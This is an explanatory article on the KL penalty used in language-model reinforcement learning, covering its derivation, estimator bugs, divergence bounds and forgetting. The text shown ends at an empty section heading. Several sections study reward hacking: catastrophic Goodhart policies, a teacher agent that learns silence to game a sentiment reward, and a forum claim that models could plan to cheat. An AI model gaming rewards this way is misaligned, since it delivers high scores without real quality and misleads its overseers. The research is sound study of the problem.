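# What a KL Penalty on Model Outputs Leaves Unprotected

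## What is a KL penalty, and what is it meant to preserve?

A KL penalty is a term that developers add to a language model's training objective to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The earlier version, called the reference model, is a frozen copy. The penalty on a response grows as its probability rises above the probability that the reference model gives it. Developers use the penalty mainly in reinforcement learning, where a model trained to raise a score can drift into producing text that reads badly but still scores well.

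The penalty depends on a set of training prompts and the probabilities that the two models give to responses. It does not directly measure much of what developers hope to keep, such as the model's skills on unrelated tasks or the reliability of its stated confidence. Whether these survive depends partly on the formula and partly on how neural networks generalise from one prompt to another.

### Language models, fine-tuning and rewards

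A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09. These products become tiny for long responses, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. A model is therefore a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy.

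Pretraining on a large body of text produces the first policy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built OpenAI's InstructGPT this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), using about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether an answer is correct, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution. RLVR commonly uses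 an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several responses to one prompt and scores each against the others.

### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the divergence is

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

Each outcome contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, weighted by its probability under P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also changes when P and Q swap places, as a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time show:

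KL(0.9 || 0.5) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

KL(0.5 || 0.9) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

If the fair coin is the reference model and the biased coin is the policy, 0.37 is the reverse KL, KL(policy || reference), which averages over the policy's outcomes. The 0.51 is the forward KL, KL(reference || policy), which averages over the reference model's outcomes. The gap widens when the policy never produces one of the outcomes. For a policy coin that always lands heads, the reverse KL is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the forward KL is infinite because the reference coin lands tails half the time.

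Lambert explains in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that reverse KL is large when the policy puts substantial probability on outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. Reverse KL is the usual choice in reinforcement learning, partly because it is averaged over responses that the policy generates during training anyway, whereas forward KL needs samples from the reference model.

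For text, the divergence between two models on a prompt is the expected sum of their divergences at each token, so it tends to grow with the length of the response. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) aimed for a divergence of 10 nats when they trained a model to write cheerful 24-token continuations of stories. That is about 0.4 nats per token, slightly more than the reverse KL between the two coins.

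### The objective and its optimum

Write D for the training prompts, π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, ρ(y|x) for the same probability under the reference model, and r(x, y) for the reward. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the reverse KL:

J(π) = average over prompts x in D of ( average over responses y from π of r(x, y) − β KL( π(·|x) || ρ(·|x) ) ).

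The outer average is over the training prompts, so a prompt outside D has no term in the objective. For each prompt, both the reward and the KL are averages over the policy's responses. A response that the policy has almost stopped giving therefore contributes almost nothing to either average, however common it was under the reference model.

In practice, the penalty is often subtracted from the reward of each sampled response, so the reward becomes r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ). This lowers the reward by 2.3β if the response is ten times as likely under π as under ρ, and raises it by the same amount if the response is a tenth as likely. The penalty on a single response can therefore be negative, although its expected value over the policy's responses cannot.

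The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. In other experiments, they found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. They therefore raised β by up to 2% per step when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β or use no penalty.

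The objective has an exact solution if the policy can take any distribution on each prompt. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ρ(y) ).

Dividing by −β turns it into a quantity to minimise:

Σ π(y) ( log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) − r(y)/β ).

Because r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms merge:

Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ).

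This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Let Z be its sum, and define

π_opt(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The expression is now KL(π || π_opt) − log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_opt. The best policy is therefore proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β).

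Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β at about 0.46, the factor exp(1/β) is about 9, so the better response has a probability of 90% under the optimal policy, matching the 90% coin. With β = 1 that probability is only 73%, and with β = 0.1 the better response is about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, and a response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability at any β.

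Real training only approaches this solution. On a task where they could estimate the optimum, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between it and the trained model after two million sampled continuations, though longer training largely closed the gap. The derivation also treats each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts.

### Why developers introduced it

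The KL penalty predates large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took it from a branch of control theory and applied it to small recurrent networks that generated melodies and molecular formulas. A network trained on existing melodies produced music that wandered without a theme. Rules of music theory could serve as a reward, but nobody could write down a reward for beauty. Earlier researchers had used the data-trained network only as a starting point, which reinforcement learning then overwrote. Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the network and penalised divergence from it, to retain what the network had learned from data and keep its samples diverse.

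Ziegler and colleagues applied the KL penalty when fine-tuning a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with rewards learned from human comparisons. The penalty was meant to encourage varied outputs and to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores were valid. In the story-continuation tasks, it also had to keep the text coherent and relevant, because the labellers judged only style. The researchers expected a sentiment reward to lead to incoherent text without a constraint.

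*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) soon provided direct evidence for the concern about the reward model. The team trained summarisation policies with a range of values of β and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Policies that stayed fairly close to the reference model improved. With further optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their predicted scores rose. The penalty slows this process by discouraging distance from the reference model, but it can still happen when β is small.

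Ouyang and colleagues used the penalty in InstructGPT, also to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. To reverse drops in performance on public language benchmarks, they also tried a term that rewarded the policy for assigning high probability to pretraining text. Their reinforcement learning prompts all came from users of OpenAI's API, so they applied the penalty on a different kind of prompt from those where performance had dropped.

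### The choice of reference model

Jaques and colleagues used the network trained on the original data as the frozen copy. In RLHF, the frozen copy is usually the SFT model, so the penalty doesn't protect anything SFT has already lost. If SFT has weakened a skill, narrowed the range of responses or distorted the model's confidence, the frozen copy has the same defect. Keeping the defect incurs no penalty, but moving back towards the pretrained model does.

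InstructGPT's reference model was already overfitted, by one ordinary measure, before the KL comparison began. Ouyang and colleagues ran SFT for 16 passes over the demonstrations, although the loss on held-out examples had begun to worsen after one. They continued because further passes improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings, which was a reasonable choice for an assistant.

The reference can also be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint, or the pretrained model itself when developers skip SFT. Some developers replace the reference at intervals with the current policy. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits this practice with helping long runs keep improving. Each replacement resets the measured divergence to zero, so the penalty no longer applies to earlier drift. Two runs can therefore have the same measured KL even if they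 have moved very different distances from the pretrained model.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The penalty remains common in RLHF, but many developers of reasoning models have dropped it. *BFS-PO* (2026) notes that DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, has no KL term. *GLM-5* (2026) removed the term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". *Learning When to Think* (2026), which trains models to decide how long to reason, sets β to zero because the behaviour it trains for, such as answering at once, is rare in the starting model. Under the formula for the optimum, a response with a very low reference probability becomes common only if its reward is large relative to β.

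*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also points out that when a program checks the answers, there is no learned reward model, so the policy cannot leave the region where such a model's training data made it reliable. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that a second model needs. The first point is a good answer to the worry about reward-model errors, but it does not address the penalty's other original purpose, retaining what the model had learned before. The GLM-5 team handled that separately. They found that successive training stages could erode earlier abilities, and added a final stage in which the model learns from its own earlier checkpoints.

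The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek kept the penalty in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and found that different domains benefit from different strengths, with a weak penalty or none sometimes best for mathematics. Lambert reports that in TMax, a project that trained agents to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The final recipe set β to zero.

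Newer methods more often limit drift from the sampling policy, the version of the model that generated the current batch of responses. In long agent tasks, that version can be several updates old by the time its responses are used for training. The software that generates responses may also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. GLM-5's method excludes a token from the update if its probability in the training software is more than twice, or less than half, its probability in the sampling software. DeepSeek discards below-average responses when the current policy has moved too far from the one that produced them.

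These limits can be essential for stable learning. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises divergence from the sampling policy in its GRPO baseline, and without that term the baseline collapsed on tasks with sparse rewards. Unlike the original penalty, however, limits on each step do not restrict how far the policy can move over many steps, because the sampling policy changes during training.

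### When the penalty pulls the wrong way

Even when the penalty is present, the code may not enforce the divergence in the formula. Computing the exact KL would require summing over every possible response, so developers estimate it from samples. One estimator, k1, is log(π/ρ) for the sampled response. Another, k3, is ρ/π − 1 + log(π/ρ), which is never negative and usually less noisy. InstructGPT used k1 and DeepSeek-Math, an early user of GRPO, used k3, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). Both estimators equal the exact KL on average when the responses come from the current policy.

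A correct estimate of the KL does not ensure a correct gradient, which is the direction in which training changes the model's parameters. Tang and Munos (2025) explain why in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. When software differentiates the estimate directly, it treats the sampled responses as fixed and leaves out how changing the policy changes which responses appear. For k1, the resulting gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference model. For k3, when there is only a single choice, the average is the gradient of the forward KL, so the policy converges to a different optimum from the one above.

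Liu and colleagues compare how strongly different versions of the penalty pull the policy toward the reference model. If a response has probability π under the policy and ρ under the reference model, the correct strength for reverse KL is log(π/ρ), but GRPO, which uses k3 in the loss, gives 1 − ρ/π. When the policy has made a response 100 times as likely as the reference model does, the correct value is 4.6 and GRPO's is 0.99. When the policy has made it 100 times less likely, the values are −4.6 and −99. GRPO's pull is therefore weak where the policy's probability is far above the reference model's, and can be very strong where it is far below.

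In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the options by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They drew fresh samples from the current policy at each step.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient for reverse KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1, subtracted from the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1, in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
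| k3, subtracted from the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3, in the loss (GRPO) | Biased | Stable |

Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward gave better results. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science, so the experiments do not establish that the correct gradient mainly helps on unfamiliar tasks. They show that a published β or KL curve is hard to interpret without knowing which estimator was used and where it was applied. The problem grows when the samples come from an older policy, and DeepSeek-V3.2 reweights its k3 estimate to correct for this.

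### What the penalty does not measure

Even a correctly implemented KL penalty does not directly measure four properties of a model. The first is behaviour on prompts outside the training set. The second is calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, because the penalty compares the policy with the reference model and does not compare either with the truth. The third is variety of outputs, because a single total of log ratios does not show how many of the acceptable responses remain in use. The fourth is internal representations, the activations that the network computes on the way to its output. These can change without increasing the penalty as long as the output probabilities on the training prompts stay the same.

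## What does a small average divergence guarantee, and for which prompts?

Developers usually monitor the KL divergence as a single number, averaged over the training prompts. A small value limits how much the policy's behaviour can have changed, but only on average and only on those prompts.

### Pinsker's inequality

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. For the fair coin and the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it is 0.4. Pinsker's inequality sets a limit on this distance:

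TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P || Q) / 2 ).

The reverse KL between the coins was 0.37 nats, so the inequality allows a distance of up to 0.43, slightly more than the true value. The forward KL gives a looser limit of about 0.5. Both limits are valid, because the distance is the same in either direction.

For a language model, an event can be any checkable property of a response, such as whether it contains a correct answer or a refusal. The inequality also covers graded scores. If a score's values span a range of at most B, its averages under P and Q differ by at most B√(KL/2). This bound holds for every such score, including ones nobody has thought to measure.

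The bound extends to sets of prompts. If the divergence averages K over a set, the average score over that set changes by at most B√(K/2). Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, prove a version for fine-tuned models, with a constant twice as large. They average the divergence over the evaluation prompts, not the training prompts.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, give a version for long responses. They study models that learn several tasks in sequence, and they bound the change in average reward on an earlier task by

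B √( H d / 2 ),

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum number of tokens in a response and d is the mean divergence per token. The product Hd is the divergence of the whole response. With H = 1,000 and d = 0.001, it is 1 nat, and the bound allows a change of 0.71B. An accuracy of 80% could fall to 9% without violating it. At d = 0.002 the bound reaches B and excludes nothing. To guarantee a change of at most 5 percentage points, d would have to be 0.000005.

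The divergence in this bound is a forward KL, with the earlier model as the reference, measured on prompts from the earlier task, whereas GRPO's penalty is meant to penalize the reverse KL on prompts from the new task. The direction matters little for a bounded score, since Pinsker's inequality holds in either direction, but the prompts matter a great deal. Luo and colleagues conclude that divergence on the new task can stand in for divergence on the old one only if the two sets of prompts are sufficiently close.

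Even on the right prompts, the bound is often too loose to be useful. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a developer draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves under mild conditions that the resulting policy's divergence from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats. For n = 19 that is about 2 nats, at which Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how much the probability of any kind of response can change. If 5% of the reference model's responses have a feature, and the reward model scores every response with it above every response without it, about 62% of the best-of-19 responses will have it.

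Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 10 nats for 24-token continuations, which is far beyond this point. At that divergence, the inequality cannot rule out a large change in the policy. Their policy may still have lost nothing important, since a policy can reach 10 nats by rewording its responses.

Guarantees about individual training steps also weaken as responses get longer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, study how well responses from a slightly older policy predict the improvement from an update. For responses of 4,096 tokens, with a divergence of at most 0.0001 at any token, the classical bound allows a prediction error of 1,677, although the reward never exceeds 1. Their tighter bounds reduce this to between 4 and 8. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shifts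 at early tokens contribute more to such error bounds, because they affect everything that follows.

### Prompts that are rare or absent

Suppose 0.1% of the training prompts are medical questions. If training shifts the policy by 10 nats on those questions and leaves it unchanged on the rest, the average divergence rises by only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the average score over all training prompts to 0.07B, but this gives no useful limit on the change for medical questions. On those questions, 10 nats is enough for the policy to always give a response that the reference model gave once in 22,000 tries.

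Li and colleagues prove that no function of the average divergence can limit the largest divergence. In their example, one context occurs with probability p and has a divergence of 1 nat, while every other context has none. The average is p nats, which can be as small as one likes, but the largest divergence is still 1 nat.

How much the average reveals about another set of prompts depends on how the frequencies differ. Let D(x) be the frequency of prompt x in training and E(x) its frequency in the set that matters, such as questions from patients. Multiplying each prompt's divergence by E(x)/D(x) turns an average over D into an average over E. If this ratio never exceeds w, then

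average KL over E ≤ w × average KL over D.

This is a change-of-measure bound. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, it limits the change in the average score over E to B√(wK/2), where K is the average divergence over D. If E contains only the medical prompts in the example, w is 1,000 and the bound on their divergence is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 nats, which equals their actual divergence. To guarantee that accuracy on medical questions changes by at most 10 percentage points, the average divergence over D would have to be at most 0.00002 nats.

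If a prompt occurs in E but never in D, the ratio is infinite and the bound allows any change, as expected when the objective has no term for that prompt.

A prompt can also be missing by chance. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts. In a random sample of that size, a kind of question that makes up one in 100,000 requests has a 73% chance of not appearing.

Even when the average is low, the penalty applies at full strength to a rare prompt that appears in training, because the prompt's reward and its divergence carry the same small weight in the objective. Under the exact optimum, a shift of 10 nats therefore occurs only if it raises the reward on that prompt by at least 10β. But a developer who watches only the average will not notice the shift, and a rule that adjusts β to keep the average near a target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, will not detect it either.

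### Rare responses to a single prompt

An average can also hide large changes among the responses to one prompt. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's responses to a question about headaches advise the user to see a doctor urgently. Training changes this share from q to a, but leaves the relative frequencies unchanged among responses with the advice and among those without it. The reverse KL is then

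a log( a/q ) + (1 − a) log( (1 − a)/(1 − q) ),

and swapping a and q gives the forward KL.

| Share of responses with the advice after training (1% before) | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | Infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 4.6 | Infinite |

Deleting the advice produces a reverse KL of only about 0.01 nats, the logarithm of the roughly 1% increase in each other response's probability. With β = 0.1, deletion improves the objective whenever responses with the advice score more than about 0.1 below the others. The exact optimum never removes the advice completely, but if the advice lowers the reward by 1, its share falls from one response in 100 to about one in 2.2 million.

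Sampling makes recovery harder. Once the advice appears in only one response in 10,000, a batch of a few hundred responses to the prompt will usually contain none, and a penalty computed from that batch gives no direct signal to restore it. Forward KL avoids this problem because its samples come from the reference model, which still gives the advice. Forward KL is infinite in the last row of the table as well as the first, because making the advice certain gives zero probability to the other 99% of the reference model's responses.

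Reverse KL is better at preventing new behaviour than at preserving old behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prefer it to a penalty on total variation distance because under reverse KL, anything impossible under the reference model stays impossible. But language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, and the divergence needed to make a behaviour common grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. A divergence of 0.01 nats is enough to raise a behaviour from one response in a million to about one in 640, and 1 nat can raise it to nearly 10%.

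*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm and then subtracts one. The rise from one in a million to one in 640 has a chi-squared divergence of about 2.4, compared with a KL divergence of 0.01.

An RLHF experiment compared the two penalties, using a small reward model to guide training and a larger one to stand in for true quality. The reference policy scored 16.4 on the larger model, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.2. The best KL penalty gave 16.8 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.9. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, and the theoretical advantage of chi-squared made little difference to the average result, although the chi-squared results varied less between runs.

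### Rewards with heavy tails

The bounds above need a score with a limited range, but a learned reward model can usually output any number. Mroueh extends the guarantee to unbounded rewards if their tails under the reference model are no heavier than a normal distribution's, meaning that the probability of extreme rewards falls off at least as quickly. If the rewards have a spread of σ, a divergence of K nats can then raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), or about 4.5σ at 10 nats.

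*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the case of heavier tails. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the proxy reward, which training maximises, as true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any chosen reward level and any positive divergence limit, some policy has an average proxy reward above that level and a divergence below that limit.

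The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t, while keeping relative probabilities the same on each side of the threshold. The responses above t then contribute at least t × c/t = c to the average reward. If their original probability was q, the divergence is roughly (c/t) log( (c/t)/q ). With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases, while the gain in reward remains.

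For example, suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the reference model. A policy can gain about 100 points of average reward with a KL divergence of 0.22 nats if 1% of its responses have rewards above 10,000. It can gain the same amount with a divergence of 0.003 nats if 0.01% of its responses have rewards above a million. If the tail were exponential, with a probability of e^(−t), either policy would have a divergence of about 100 nats.

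Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true utility is light-tailed under the reference model, a policy's average true utility approaches the reference model's as the divergence approaches zero. Together, these results mean that a policy can have arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no divergence and no more true utility than the reference model, an outcome the researchers call catastrophic Goodhart.

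The theorem assumes that the proxy reward has a finite average under the reference model, that each token is added to the text, and that the reward depends only on the finished text. It does not assume that the error is independent of utility. If the two are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the opposite happens, and the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

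The theorem proves that harmful policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues note that these policies are not the only optimum and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses it samples, and it is unlikely ever to sample one with a probability of one in a trillion.

Their measurements also suggest that current reward models are safe from this failure. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts from a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and the rewards looked approximately normally distributed. Scores for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered only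 a small part of the possible texts, so it cannot exclude more extreme rewards elsewhere.

A bounded reward rules out the failure, so the theorem does not apply when a program scores each answer as right or wrong. Bounding the reward is less attractive when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid very large losses if its developers capped the reward.

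Light tails do not prevent ordinary over-optimisation, such as the decline in summary quality that Stiennon and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such declines occur because error and utility are not independent, so features that raise a response's error may also lower its utility. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

### Sentences and long-run plans

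A respondent in the online discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* argued that the penalty works mainly at the level of sentences. In their view, it keeps the text natural and prevents gibberish but does little to restrain long-term plans. A model could still write fluent paragraphs concluding that it should cheat.

Formally, the penalty applies to whole responses, since the divergences at each token add up. If the reference model follows some plan in 1% of its responses and the policy follows it every time, the divergence is at least 4.6 nats, whether the plan appears in the first sentence or emerges gradually. If the reference model follows the plan in only one of a billion responses, the divergence is at least 20.7 nats. This supports the more optimistic view of the person who opened the discussion, that limits on policy change make extremely unexpected solutions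 less likely, though not impossible.

The respondent's argument is stronger as a claim about the size of the penalty. The penalty for a plan depends on the plan's probability under the reference model, not on its consequences. Once the policy has started on the plan, the remaining text may be quite probable under the reference model, so the later tokens add little. A penalty of 4.6 nats averages 0.0046 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. Unusual wording that adds 0.1 nats at every token would total 100 nats over the same length.

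Cohen and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral writing the student's replies. The agent's reward was the positive sentiment of those replies, and a hard limit kept its total divergence from Mixtral within 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agents learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which Mixtral predicted more silence. GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts and chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

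Lengthening the episodes without raising the limit lowered the average divergence per token, but the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. The researchers therefore recommend that developers monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token.

They also argue that the reference model assigns too much probability to such behaviour. If making a response pattern certain adds 10 nats to the KL divergence, the reference model gives that pattern a probability of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence. Closeness to a model of human behaviour therefore does not guarantee closeness to human behaviour. If people never do something and the model does it 1% of the time, a policy that copies the model exactly has zero reverse KL from the model but infinite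 reverse KL from people.

Their theoretical result extends this to an idealised predictor that assigns some probability to every computable explanation of its data. One such explanation is that people will behave normally until some unprecedented event and then pursue the reward by any means. If describing the event and the new behaviour takes 20 extra bits, the predictor gives this explanation at least 2^(−20) of the weight it gives to normal behaviour continuing. A policy can then switch to the new behaviour with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats, however long the behaviour continues. No real language model is such a predictor, and the researchers say their experiment confirms only parts of the argument.

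Laidlaw and colleagues show that when a chatbot gives a single response, penalising divergence in its choices is equivalent to penalising divergence in the situations those choices lead to. The equivalence fails when an environment reacts to each choice. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy made similar choices to it, but moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

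With the best setting for each method, a KL penalty on choices gave a median true reward of −73,400 in that simulation, about the same as the reference policy's −72,600. A KL penalty on situations and choices together gave −48,900, and training without a penalty gave −599,000. The penalty on choices therefore prevented the sharp drop in reward seen without a penalty, but it did not improve on the reference policy. The researchers expected the difference between the two penalties to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, too.

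### No guarantee does not mean that behaviour will change

The bounds describe the worst policy consistent with a given divergence, but training does not search for that policy. It starts from the reference model and changes parameters that all prompts share, so an update for one prompt may or may not change the responses to another.

A model with two parameters, a and b, can illustrate both possibilities. It answers yes or no, and the log-odds of "yes" are a + b on a training prompt about arithmetic, a − b on a question about history and 3a + b on a question about medicine. Both parameters start at zero, so "yes" has a probability of 50% on all three prompts. A penalty on the arithmetic prompt depends only on a + b. Moving to a = 5 and b = −5 therefore changes nothing on that prompt and incurs no penalty, but it makes "yes" almost certain on the other two.

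Gradient training on the arithmetic prompt does not lead there, because it changes a and b by equal amounts. If both rise by 0.1, the probability of "yes" on the history question does not change. On the medical question, the log-odds rise by 0.4 and the divergence is 0.02 nats, compared with 0.2 and 0.005 nats on the arithmetic prompt. The penalty would limit this side effect, since a smaller change on the arithmetic prompt also means a smaller change on the medical one.

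Nobody can tell from the formula which prompts will behave like the history question in a real network and which like the medical one. That takes experiments, and their results differ. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), in *RL's Razor*, and Khan and colleagues found that models that diverge more on the new task's prompts also forget more elsewhere. The worst-case bounds give no reason to expect this pattern. Luo and colleagues, however, found that models still forgot earlier tasks with the penalty in place.

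## Do skills on other tasks survive when the penalty covers only the new task?

A developer who trains a model on mathematics rarely has a list of every other skill the model should keep, let alone prompts to test them all. Several experiments suggest that divergence on the mathematics prompts is a rough indicator of what is happening to those other skills. Few experiments have directly tested whether a penalty on the mathematics prompts also protects them, and the results are mixed.

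### Divergence on the new task as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. In three experiments, they trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or software tool use. The SFT responses for mathematics came from a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, and those for chemistry from GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a fourth experiment, they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

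For the language models, the researchers measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. Because heavier training can increase both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on these benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. They fell most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses.

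The researchers then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. This required many full training runs under different conditions, which would take a lot of compute with language models, so they built a small image task. A three-layer network first learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It answered the second question by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing.

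Forward KL on the digit images predicted the loss on clothing with an R² of 0.96, so a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation between runs. The SFT and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve. The R² was 0.93 for reverse KL, but only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the network's weights had moved. In the language models, the R² for forward KL was 0.71.

Reinforcement learning tends to end up close to the reference model because it can only reweight responses that the model already gives. Among all policies that always answer correctly, the one with the smallest reverse KL keeps the reference model's correct responses in their original proportions and drops the rest. If the reference model is right with probability s, the divergence of this policy is −log s, which is 0.69 nats when s is 50% and 3.9 nats when s is 2%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that with a right-or-wrong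 reward, reinforcement learning converges to the closest perfect policy even without a penalty. The proof assumes a family of policies with a simpler geometry than a neural network's, so it helps explain the tendency but does not guarantee that a neural network will converge this way.

SFT, by contrast, moves the network toward whatever answers its examples give. In one version of the image task, the examples labelled every even digit as 0. The labels in the first phase of training had been random digits of the right parity, so a network that had learned them perfectly would give each of the five even digits a probability of 20% when shown an even digit. That network already answers every question correctly, so it doesn't need to change. Always answering 0 for even digits would move it ln 5 (about 1.6) nats in reverse KL and infinitely far in forward KL.

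If forgetting depends on divergence rather than the training method, SFT with better-chosen labels should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. The researchers tested this by calculating, for each image, the perfectly accurate distribution of labels closest to the original network's output. SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution preserved more of the network's ability to recognize clothing than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and retaining old skills. These results are the study's best evidence that divergence is more than a correlate of forgetting, but the oracle test covers only the image task, where the ideal labels are easy to compute.

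None of the language-model or robot runs had a KL penalty. Only the image task included a penalised variant of GRPO, with a coefficient of 0.1, and the paper's argument does not depend on it. The results therefore show that low divergence and retention go together, and that reinforcement learning tends to produce both without a penalty, but not what a penalty would add. Luo and colleagues later described the study as crediting part of the retention to GRPO's KL penalty, although the language-model runs had none.

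### Weaker correlations in later experiments

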